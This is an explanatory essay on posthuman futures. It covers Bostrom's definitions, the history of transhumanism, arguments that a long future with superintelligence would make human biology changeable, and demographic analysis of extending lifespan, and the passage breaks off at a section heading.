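# Posthuman futures: what changes when human lifespan, cognition and other biological limits can be altered

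## What "posthuman" means and where the idea comes from

A posthuman is a being that has gone far past at least one basic limit of present human life, such as how long a person can stay healthy or how difficult an idea they can understand. Everyone so far has had one body, one brain, a lifespan of at most about 120 years, and a fairly narrow range of intelligence and mood. Philosophers use the word "posthuman" mostly when arguing over whether people should use technology to remove such limits. *Transhumanists* hold that people should be free to do so, and that the results could be very good. *Bioconservatives* believe there are strong reasons not to alter human nature in this way.

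The word "posthuman" is confusing because writers use it for quite different things. Some mean a kind of being, some mean a state of civilisation, and a group of humanities scholars use it for a line of criticism unrelated to longer lives or better brains.

### A kind of being

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), defined a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. By that he meant a central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any human alive today could reach without new technology. He named three central capacities:

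- *Healthspan* is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive, in mind and body.
- *Cognition* covers memory, reasoning and attention, along with special faculties such as the ability to understand music, humour or mathematics.
- *Emotion* is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and to other people.

He did not claim that the list is complete, or that its items are independent of one another. Emotion and cognition plainly overlap.

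To count as posthuman, a capacity must greatly exceed the best that any present human can do. A drug that gave an ordinary person the memory of the best memoriser now living would not make anyone posthuman. Bostrom illustrates the difference with an imagined life. At first your bad knee heals, you concentrate better, and you take up the saxophone and start a novel. All of this is still within the human range. Later you celebrate your 170th birthday and talk with your friends in a language that expresses thoughts no unaugmented human could follow, and by then you are posthuman. Bostrom does not specify how far beyond the human maximum counts as "greatly" exceeding it.

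A person needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman, so someone who stayed fit for 400 years with an unremarkable mind would qualify. The definition also doesn't imply that being posthuman is good. Bostrom writes about *modes of being*, meaning sets of capacities and general conditions within which people could live many different lives, and he grants that some posthuman modes of being would be wretched, as some human ones are. He argues separately that others would be very good.

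### A state of civilisation

In another paper the same author used the adjective for whole societies. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called a civilisation's situation a "posthuman condition" if it has at least one of six features:

- more than one trillion people;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of people who think at a level more than two standard deviations above today's human maximum;
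- near-complete control, for most people and most of the time, over what reaches their senses;
- psychological suffering that has become rare;
- any other change as large or as deep as one of these.

For comparison, average world life expectancy was 67 years when Bostrom wrote, and the United Nations expected just over nine billion people by 2050. Meeting the cognitive marker would require a large part of the population to score 30 IQ points above the cleverest person now alive, since a standard deviation on the IQ scale is 15 points. Bostrom conceded that the list is vague and arbitrary, and its last item is open-ended, so whether a future state of affairs qualifies will often be a matter of judgement.

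A posthuman condition does not require altered bodies as such. Bostrom wanted a term for a level of technological or economic development at which the basic terms of human life have changed radically, whatever the cause. A trillion people with bodies just like ours, living in settlements across space, would meet the population marker. A world in which most people spent most of their hours in virtual surroundings of their own choosing would meet the marker on sensory input. A life expectancy of 500 years, however, is hard to picture without some change to the body. There could also be a posthuman without a posthuman condition, if a single person stayed young for three centuries while the rest of the world went on as before. Bostrom thought a permanent plateau short of the posthuman condition relatively unlikely, but that is a prediction and not part of the definition.

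### A school of criticism

Critical posthumanists, such as N. Katherine Hayles and Rosi Braidotti, use "posthuman" in another sense. They criticize the humanist picture of man as a rational, self-governing individual who stands apart from and above animals and machines. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), the historian Ingrid Dunér describes them as examining and taking apart the hierarchies that humanism set up. The best-known text is Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), which welcomed the mixing of organism and machine. Dunér thinks some readers are mistaken to take it literally, because Haraway wanted to question the borders between humans, animals and machines, not to enhance people.

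Critical posthumanists are often hostile to transhumanism. According to Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), Hayles and Braidotti accuse it of making unwarranted claims about universal humanity, putting humans at the centre of everything, and keeping alive a politics of selfish individualism and property. On this view, transhumanism continues humanism with better technology. Bostrom set Hayles's concept of the posthuman aside in a footnote as completely different from his own.

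### Enhancement and therapy

A therapy cures or relieves a disease, while an enhancement raises a capacity. Transhumanists and bioconservatives both accept ordinary medicine, as Bostrom notes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), but bioconservatives tend to start objecting when medicine goes beyond therapy.

The line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. Dunér remarks that medical advances in the second half of the twentieth century made it harder, because restoring, preventing and improving began to overlap. A vaccine, for example, gives the body a new defence without treating any illness. In a case from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, a couple using IVF must choose between two embryos that are identical except that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma. Choosing the embryo without the gene cures nobody, yet no one would call the resulting child enhanced in any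 interesting sense.

Ageing is the hardest case to classify as therapy or enhancement. Everyone ages, so slowing the process would lift people above the human norm. But ageing also raises the risk of heart disease, cancer and dementia, and preventing those diseases would seem to be conventional medicine. A long enough series of treatments, each of them a therapy, could give people a posthuman healthspan.

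A defender of the distinction between therapy and enhancement can reply that some cases are clear even if others are not. For example, setting a broken leg is therapy, and giving someone twice the best memory on record is enhancement. That seems right, but the unclear cases are a bigger problem for any rule that would permit all therapy and forbid all enhancement, because such a rule needs a sharp line between the two and there isn't one. Bostrom's definition of a posthuman avoids the problem because it compares capacities with the present human maximum, regardless of whether the intervention was a cure.

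### From Haldane to the longtermists

Histories of the subject often begin with the Sumerian epic of King Gilgamesh, who finds a plant that would prolong his life but loses it to a snake. Dunér is sceptical of tracing the idea back that far. She argues that the modern idea depends on Darwin, because once people believed that every species is changing, they could think of humanity as unfinished and wonder who would direct its next stage.

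In 1923 the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in his essay *Daedalus* that people would use genetics to become taller, healthier and cleverer, and that gestation in artificial wombs would be commonplace. He expected people to find these changes indecent and unnatural, as they do almost any biological invention when they first hear of it. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined that people would live in an unmodified body for 60 to 120 years, devoted to dancing, poetry and love, and would then replace their organs one by one with mechanical parts. Eventually they would connect their brains electrically to form compound minds that hardly ever died. Most would move to colonies in space, and Earth might become a zoo for the unmodified, run so well that they wouldn't notice they were in one. Both men were socialists,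 and Bell and Taillandier stress that both thought abolishing capitalism was a necessary step toward these futures.

The name "transhumanism" came from Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. Scholars have dated his coinage to 1927, 1951 and 1957. Dunér shows that it was 1951, citing a private note of 11 February in which Huxley took the word "transhuman" from T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party* and proposed "Transhumanism" as a name for the religion of the future. (A French engineer, Jean Coutrot, had used the French form in 1937 for something different.) Huxley used the term in a lecture that April, and it reached a wide public through his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* (reprinted in a journal in 2015). The essay compares humankind to a man suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, who was not asked and cannot refuse. Huxley's formula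 for the new belief was "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he hoped to achieve this through education, spiritual training, better towns and a population policy. He did not propose implants or 500-year lives, which is partly why some present-day transhumanists deny that he gave them more than a word. Dunér disagrees, persuasively, because the idea that humans now steer evolution and ought to do it deliberately runs from Huxley through the later movement.

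Huxley was also a prominent eugenicist. He became a fellow of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1925, sat on its council from 1931, and was its president from 1959 to 1962, starting two years after the essay appeared. He writes in the essay that "quality of people, not mere quantity" must be the aim. The immediate subject is population growth, but the phrase is hard to read innocently coming from a eugenicist. Huxley attacked Nazi race science, but democracies practised eugenics too. In the United States, officials forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963.

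Like bioconservatives, transhumanists today condemn those programmes, and they want individuals to make the choices that eugenicists gave to the state. The historian Alison Bashford, whose work Dunér builds on, considers this the only real difference between Huxley's project and that of today's transhumanists. The difference matters more if eugenics was wrong because it coerced people than if it was wrong because it graded them by quality.

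After the Second World War, computers joined biology as a source of such hopes. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. An intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, including scientific research, is now usually called a *superintelligence*. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years. He thought people might also reach it by linking themselves to computers or improving their own brains.

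An organised movement took shape in California. Max More and Tom Bell, students at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. The Extropians wanted endless self-transformation, free markets and as little government as possible, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on their email list. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, to include people with other political views and make the subject respectable in universities. Bostrom, who writes this history as a participant, says the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005.

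Several of the same people later shaped early *longtermism*, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in 2002 to describe disasters that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Anders Sandberg and Robin Hanson, who later wrote on humanity's long-term prospects, had been regulars among the Extropians. Toby Ord wrote with Bostrom in defence of cognitive enhancement before he published a leading longtermist book in 2020. Bell and Taillandier trace how longtermist philosophers and donors took up Bostrom's arguments about the enormous number of future beings, organic or digital, whose welfare might be at stake. Longtermism and transhumanism remain distinct, though,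 because a person can care a great deal about the far future and want it to stay human.

### Five levels of objection

Opposition to these ideas brought together religious conservatives on the right with environmentalists and critics of globalisation on the left. The most prominent bioconservatives have been Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who in 2004 called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. Opponents of posthumanity object on very different grounds, so Bostrom sorted their objections into five levels.

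| Level | Objection in brief | What the objector claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is impossible | Nobody will ever be able to create posthumans |
| 1 | It costs too much | The attempt would be too dangerous, too expensive or too distracting; side effects belong here |
| 2 | It would harm society | Success would bring inequality, discrimination or conflict between humans and posthumans |
| 3 | The lives would be worse | Posthuman lives would have less value for those who live them than human lives have |
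| 4 | We could not benefit | Even if the lives were as good or better, it would be bad for us to become posthuman or to create posthumans |

Levels 0 to 2 rest on predictions, so evidence can bear on them directly. Levels 3 and 4 concern what is worth having, so a successful experiment could refute someone at level 0 without affecting an opponent's position at level 3. Critics do not always keep to one level. Fukuyama's fear of violence and oppression belongs mainly at level 2, but it also depends on a view about what gives all humans equal dignity, which is not a prediction. Kass's worry that mastery over human nature would drain the meaning from work, sex and the life cycle is closer to level 3.

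Level 4 is the easiest to overlook. Someone may agree that an angel's life is better than a human's and still doubt that becoming an angel would be good for *her*, perhaps because she suspects the angel would be somebody else.

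## Why a long future with superintelligence would make human biology changeable

The level 0 objection, that nobody will ever be able to create posthumans, is hard to defend because it covers all future time. Even if nobody born this century lives to 500, which may well be true, the objection also requires that nobody will find a way in the next ten thousand years. Bostrom built an argument on this point in *The Future of Humanity*, the paper that listed the six markers of a posthuman condition. The argument doesn't depend on any assumption about artificial intelligence, but superintelligence could make the wait much shorter.

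### Four families of scenario

Bostrom sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction here means that humanity dies out and leaves nothing in its place. If *Homo sapiens* disappeared because our descendants gradually turned into another species, he would count that as a transformation, which he discusses separately.

Under recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and people rebuild it. Bostrom doubts that this could go on indefinitely, because whatever caused each collapse would have to defeat every attempt to avoid it without ever killing everyone.

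In a plateau scenario, technology stops changing the basic conditions of human life. This could happen near today's level of technology, but only if a period of exceptionally fast change were ending now. If growth continued at the rate of the half-century before Bostrom wrote, the world of 2100 would be almost 50 times richer than his own. Technology could also advance much further, then level off permanently before humanity reached a posthuman condition. This second possibility is the more serious alternative to a posthuman future, and most of Bostrom's argument is about why such a plateau probably wouldn't last.

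### The argument

His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physical law permits beings with far longer lives and far greater capacities than ours.
2. Difficulty that divides into feasible steps delays a change but does not prevent it.
3. If people could make the change and refused to, their refusal would prevent it only if it were global and permanent.
4. So the longer technological civilisation lasts, the less likely it is to stay within the human condition throughout.

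The evidence for premise 1 is indirect, since nobody can examine a being that doesn't exist yet. Researchers can study physical systems that nobody can build yet by simulating them on computers and deriving their properties from established physical laws. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this "theoretical applied science", and Bostrom thinks it is arguably the best way to judge whether an imagined technology is feasible, though it doesn't always give a clear answer. The premise seems safe for lifespan, because ageing is a biochemical process and no known law of physics forbids repairing a body that can take in fresh material and energy.

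Premise 2 depends on what kind of difficulty scientists face. If they face a thousand hard problems that they can solve one after another, they will eventually finish, though it will take a long time. They would fail permanently only if every route required an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. Medicine does not look like that so far. Doctors have changed what bodies can do piece by piece, with vaccines, artificial hips and pacemakers, and each was useful before the next existed.

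A refusal would meet the standard in premise 3 only if enough people turned against research that now seems almost impossible to stop. Their decision would have to bind every country and underground laboratory, and last for tens of thousands of years through every change of government and opinion.

But the conclusion is about the posthuman condition, which need not involve altered bodies. To extend it to human biology, Bostrom needs a bolder claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological work doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour decides where the piles build up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. Control over ageing, memory and mood would then arrive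 at some point even if nobody prioritised it, because better instruments and general understanding would make it easy.

The conjecture could be false. Some physically possible technologies might be too hard ever to develop, or people might permanently avoid one area of technology while continuing with the rest. But the weaker version, that most physically possible technologies are eventually developed, is enough to make changes to human biology likely. Medical research already aims at several of these changes.

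### The arithmetic

If civilisation survives and has a 5% chance of leaving the human condition each century, the chance that it remains in that condition for 50 centuries is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation could revert to the human condition, for instance after a disaster. Suppose the chance of leaving the human condition is 5% per century and the chance of returning is 1%. In the long run, departures and returns must balance, so if *h* is the share of time spent in the human condition, 0.05*h* = 0.01(1 − *h*), and *h* is 1/6. After 50 centuries, the chance that civilisation is in the human condition would be about 20%, and in more than half of those cases it would have left and come back. Bostrom suggests that the chance of reverting may itself fall over time, which would bring the long-run share below 1/6.

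These percentages are invented. If the chance stays constant, its size affects only how long the change takes. Whether the chance shrinks over time matters more. The last two rows of the table show chances that start at 5% and then decline.

| Chance of leaving in each century | Never left after 50 centuries | Never left after 500 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 8% | practically zero |
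| 1% throughout | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% throughout | 95% | 61% |
| 5%, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 80% | 71% |
| 5%, then half as much each century | 90% | 90% |

In his discussion of recurrent collapse, Bostrom says the cycle of collapse and recovery is certain to break eventually unless the chance of a breakout falls to zero fast enough. Fast enough means that the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the chance halves every century, the total is finite, and civilisation will probably remain in the human condition for ever. If the chance is 5% in the first century, 5%/2 in the second, 5%/3 in the third and so on, the total is infinite, so civilisation is certain to leave the human condition eventually, but it would take more than 50 million years for the chance of having left to reach one half.

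The calculation also assumes that there is some chance of leaving the human condition. Someone who thinks there is a 10% probability that a permanent barrier blocks every route must put the probability of never leaving at 10% or more, however many centuries pass. So the argument shows that a permanent human condition needs a special explanation, such as a barrier or a refusal that strengthens with time, but it can't rule one out.

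### What superintelligence adds

Nothing so far rules out a wait of 20,000 years. People who expect a much shorter wait usually do so because of the feedback I. J. Good described, in which machines design better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom points out that feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, because researchers make the easiest improvements first and later ones take more work. Suppose each generation of machines is twice as good at design as the one before. If each new generation takes three times as much design work as the last, it will take one and a half times as long, and progress will slow down. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will arrive in three quarters of the previous time. A first step of one year would then lead, in theory, to an unlimited number of steps within four years. Real machines would hit physical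 limits well before that, so the growth would also have to last long enough to bring about a posthuman condition.

Predictions about when this would happen have a poor record. Good thought such a machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000, Vinge predicted about 2023, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose 2045. Bostrom noticed that the expected date had been moving back by roughly a year every year.

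Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has worked as a biologist, gave a more cautious estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of copies of AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guessed that they would achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology that humans would otherwise make in 50 to 100, and he called this the "compressed 21st century".

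His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on his belief that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, has driven more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent limits progress, a large supply of artificial talent should help a great deal.

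Amodei also listed what intelligence can't easily overcome:

- the speed of the physical world, because cells take time to grow and animals take time to age;
- the need for data, which in biology is often noisy or missing;
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems;
- constraints that come from people, including regulation and clinical trials;
- the laws of physics.

He thinks only the last of these is absolute, because clever researchers can often get around the others. A good enough laboratory model of a human organ, for example, could replace some animal experiments. But scientists still have to repeat experiments a certain number of times, and each takes a certain amount of time. This is why he can imagine a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but doubts that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in one. Enough parallel work could fit an enormous number of experiments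 into a decade, but a single year leaves time for very few rounds of trying something, seeing it fail and trying again.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes a related criticism of people who imagine superintelligences drawing impossible conclusions from almost no data. The criticism seems right, and it counts against an overnight transformation. It applies less to Amodei, because the AI systems he envisions would run experiments and collect their own data.

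### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

The years in Amodei's forecast begin only once the AI he described exists. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that such AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further. It is therefore too early to test the tenfold figure, but events in 2026 are relevant to his claim that fields will speed up by very different amounts depending on how much waiting they involve.

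Mathematics involves hardly any waiting, since nobody has to grow a cell culture, and it has moved extremely fast. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. In October, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems, fully solving 63% of them and settling special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of computing on average. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine in ten remained unsolved.

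Proofs do not cure anyone directly. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no immediate practical uses for the October results, but he expected some to follow once people understood the new ideas.

Drug development has moved at a very different speed. On 9 September Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, of rentosertib, a drug it found with generative AI. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within two to four years of diagnosis. According to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, the company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year.

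Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports that Insilico expects to enrol its last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029, apply for approval in March 2030 and receive it that September, four years after the first dose. Recruitment takes about 26 months, the last patient's treatment takes 12, and analysis, paperwork and official review take up most of the rest. Only the treatment time depends on how fast the disease develops. More hospitals, more money or a quicker regulator could shorten the other three years, but an AI system can't supply those by reasoning alone.

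Amodei expects clinical trials to be a bottleneck, but he argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval can come quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He also relies on running many trials at once, since a thousand four-year trials that start together still finish in four years.

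Parallel trials don't help when each treatment builds on the results of the last. At Amodei's figure of about a year per drug, a decade would leave time for five to ten such rounds at most. At the pace of Insilico's final trial, it would leave time for one or two. The compressed century therefore depends heavily on how often researchers must see results in people before taking the next step. Ageing is especially hard to test because it happens over decades. Amodei acknowledges this and hopes for better animal and cell models. The delays in current trials weaken the case that a century of progress could happen in five to ten years, but they barely affect the long-run argument, since even a treatment that needed ten successive rounds of fifty-year trials would be ready in five centuries.

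### Barriers, bans and extinction

One objection to premise 2 is that some systems become unmanageable as they grow. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety devices often make complex systems less safe, because every addition creates new ways for parts to interact badly. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had hit such a barrier. Bostrom replies that a barrier in one technology wouldn't be enough to prevent a posthuman condition, because biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and anything else that could lead to one would all have to fail. This reply is persuasive for the condition as a whole, since many routes lead to it, but less so for a particular change, such as a tenfold increase in a living brain's memory, which might have only one or two routes.

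The objection also has a mathematical version, aimed at superintelligence. For many kinds of problem, the computing power needed rises so steeply with the problem's size that no computer could solve much larger cases, and some critics conclude that AI will never be much better than people at real tasks. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this reasoning leaves out too much, including extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. A chess program, for instance, can beat every human player without solving chess, because it only needs to play somewhat better than they do.

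A better objection is that a lasting ban could prevent these changes even if they are possible. Human cloning offers some evidence that restraint can hold. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries then prohibited the cloning of people, and nobody has given good evidence of having cloned one. But thirty years is very short compared with ten thousand. Few people badly want a clone of themselves, while nearly everyone would like to avoid becoming frail. A ban on treatments for ageing would therefore face far more pressure, and would have to stop patients from travelling to places where the treatments were legal.

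Bostrom adds that a ban lasting millennia would probably need extraordinary enforcement, such as worldwide surveillance or technology that changed what people want, and that a society run this way might already count as posthuman under his open-ended definition. This reply supports his thesis about the posthuman condition, but it doesn't show that human biology will change, because a world state that watched everyone forever could keep their bodies unchanged.

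Superintelligence makes such a state easier to imagine. Although it would make forbidden research easier to carry out, it could also make that research easier to detect and help a government outlast its opponents. Bostrom gives the plateau "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse, because a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance and control might choose to preserve the status quo. This kind of entrenchment is called *lock-in*, in which values or institutions become so fixed that they persist for a very long time. Lock-in is the most plausible way for the chance of change to shrink quickly, as in the bottom row of the table. A permanent refusal therefore remains possible, but probably only through a concentration of power that many bioconservatives would hate.

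The earlier arithmetic is conditional on humanity surviving, but extinction might come first. If both extinction and a posthuman condition are possible in each century, their relative probabilities determine which is more likely to happen first. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity will fail to survive the next five centuries at 30%, partly on the basis of a controversial probabilistic argument. That is about 7% per century. If the chance of reaching a posthuman condition is 5% per century, extinction would come first in nearly three cases out of five. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century.

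Both men's estimates are little more than judgements, and Bostrom notes that people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. He also thinks the risk may be concentrated in the next few centuries and fall once a civilisation has survived the creation of superintelligence and spread to other planets. But some technologies that could change human biology could also end human life, so speeding them all up doesn't necessarily make humanity more likely to become posthuman before it goes extinct.

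### Can, will and should

The argument is strongest as a claim about what people will be able to do. If civilisation survives and research continues, people seem very likely to eventually gain the power to alter lifespan, cognition and mood. But Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all.

Predictions about posthumans differ in how many people would have to use the technology. One willing person is enough for a posthuman to exist, but a life expectancy of 500 years would require most of a population to have access to treatment and accept it, generation after generation. Cost, law, religion and taste would all affect the outcome, as would the order in which technologies arrived. People who had safe treatments for ageing but no way to improve memory would face different choices from people who could improve memory but not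 treat ageing.

None of this shows that people *should* make these changes. Bostrom prefers the term "technological development" to "progress" because greater capability can make life worse. Someone certain that the changes are coming could still think them disastrous and try to delay them, or try to influence which come first and who controls them. If a lasting refusal is possible, people have a real choice, and whether they should refuse depends on what longer lives and altered minds would be like for the people who had them.

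## Lifespan: what follows if ageing no longer sets the limit

Lifespan is the easiest human limit to describe in numbers. The basic measure is the *mortality hazard*, the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die within the year. In rich countries, this chance is very low in childhood, rises in the late teens and then changes little until about age 30. After that it doubles roughly every eight years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this exponential rise in 1825, and Gompertz's law still fits adult deaths well.

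If the yearly risk of death is 0.07% at 30 and doubles every eight years, it reaches about 9% at 86 and 18% at 94. Few people survive many years at that rate. Among Swedes born in 1922, 2% of women and 0.5% of men reached 100, according to *Swedish centenarian health*.

### Why curing one disease adds so little

An 80-year-old cured of cancer still has high and rising risks of heart disease, stroke, dementia and pneumonia. Gompertz's law, under which an adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, gives a rough estimate of the benefit of a cure. If medicine prevented a share *s* of deaths at every age, people would reach any given risk of death 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) years later than they do now. Preventing half of all deaths would therefore delay that risk by eight years, and preventing a quarter, roughly cancer's share in many rich countries, would delay it by 3.3 years.

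Studies of recorded deaths also find small gains. Sun, Liang and colleagues (*Global patterns and trends in cancer-related premature death*, 2025) calculated that ending all cancer deaths between the ages of 30 and 69 would add 1.16 years to life expectancy worldwide, and 1.44 years in the most developed countries. In those countries, 63% of cancer deaths occur outside that age range, mostly at older ages, so ending all cancer deaths would add more, but probably still only a few years. In Spain, age-adjusted death rates from cancer fell by about 30% between 1980 and 2024. Llorca, Gómez-Acebo and colleagues (*Changes in life expectancy due to trends in cancer mortality rates*, 2026) found that this fall accounted for 0.62 of the 9.0 years of life expectancy that men gained, and 0.80 of the 8.1 years that women gained.

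The gains from prevention are similarly limited. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* estimated that eliminating all 51, including smoking and high blood pressure, would add 6.26 years to men's life expectancy and 5.05 years to women's.

Changing the rate of ageing has a much larger effect. The table below shows a simplified population whose mortality hazard is 0.07% at age 30 and then follows Gompertz's law unless an intervention changes it.

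| Change from age 30 onwards | Median age at death |
|---|---|
| None (hazard doubles every 8 years) | 82 |
| A quarter of deaths prevented at every age | 85 |
| Half of deaths prevented at every age | 89 |
| Nine in ten deaths prevented at every age | 108 |
| Ageing at half speed (doubling every 16 years) | 117 |
| Ageing at a tenth of the speed (doubling every 80 years) | 291 |
| No ageing (hazard stays at 0.07%) | 1,020 |

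Halving the speed of ageing would extend life more than preventing nine in ten deaths. But even a tenfold slowdown would leave the median lifespan below 300 years, because the risk of death would still rise exponentially with age. Lives of a thousand years would require treatments that stop this rise, or that repair the body often enough to keep bringing the risk back down.

### Life at a constant hazard

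In the last row of the table, a person's chance of surviving another *t* years is e^(−0.0007*t*). Mean remaining life is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years, and the median is about 990. One person in ten would die within 150 years, and one in twenty would live more than another 4,200. Age would no longer help predict how long someone had left, since a healthy 900-year-old would have the same prospects as a healthy 20-year-old.

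The figure of 0.0007 comes from Bostrom (2026), who uses it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to weigh longer lives against the risks of AI. He bases it on the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. The ends of that range give means of 2,000 and 1,250 years, so the exact number is only a rough guide. A much higher constant hazard, just under 0.2% a year, would still give a life expectancy above 500 years, one of his markers of a posthuman condition. In the simplified population, people face that hazard at about age 42.

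Most deaths in the early twenties have external causes, such as road accidents, suicide and violence. These causes have little effect on life expectancy today. Removing a 0.05% risk of a fatal accident would barely change the outlook for an 86-year-old with a 9% chance of dying this year. If everyone kept a 20-year-old's risk of dying, however, that 0.05% would account for most deaths, and halving the total risk would add more than 1,400 years to life expectancy, compared with eight today.

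Small risks would reduce life expectancy by far more than they do now. A hobby with a one in 10,000 chance of death each year now shortens a 30-year-old's life expectancy by about seven weeks. At a constant annual hazard of 0.0007, it would shorten it by nearly 180 years. People might become extremely cautious in response, or they might go on ignoring small risks, as most drivers do now.

Bostrom calls his estimate conservative because superintelligence could also reduce accidents, infections and suicidal depression. That is reasonable, but the estimate also assumes that the world stays as safe as a rich country in peacetime for many centuries. However good the medicine, a very long life would depend heavily on politics. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. One such war every hundred years would add about 0.0003 to the annual risk of death and reduce the mean lifespan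 from 1,400 years to 1,000.

### The dispute over limits

Demographers disagree about whether life expectancy is approaching a ceiling. In 2002 Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, and they saw no sign of a limit. In 2024 S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains had slowed considerably since 1990 in the eight countries where people lived longest. They concluded that radical life extension is implausible in this century unless someone finds a way to slow ageing.

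Newer work confirms the slowdown but casts doubt on a biological limit as the cause. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, examined 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. From 1992 to the mid-2000s, men gained about 100 days of life expectancy a year and women about 72. By 2018–2019, these gains had shrunk to 55 days for men and 35 for women. But in the 2010s the regions where people live longest were still gaining about two and a half months a year for men and one and a half for women. The slowdown was concentrated in regions that were already behind, and it coincided with worse trends in deaths between ages 55 and 74. A biological limit should have slowed gains in the leading regions first.

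Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, followed people by year of birth instead. In the longest-lived of 23 rich countries, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Had this continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, they expect the gains to be 37% to 52% smaller for people born between 1939 and 2000, with no birth year averaging 100. When they tested their methods on people born from 1919 to 1938, some forecasts were too low, though not by enough to explain the whole slowdown.

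More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller reductions in deaths before the age of five. In the early twentieth century, rich countries saved huge numbers of small children, each of whom gained several decades of life. They can't repeat that gain because so few small children now die.

This dispute matters for pensions and hospitals, but it has little bearing on posthuman lifespans. Even at Oeppen and Vaupel's pace of three months a year, life expectancy would take more than 1,600 years to rise from 85 to 500. And Olshansky's conclusion has an exception for treatments that slow ageing, which are what transhumanists hope for. The molecular biologist William Mair makes the same point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). He accepts Olshansky's findings but notes that nobody was trying to slow human ageing in those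 decades, so the data can't show whether it is possible.

### Can anything slow ageing?

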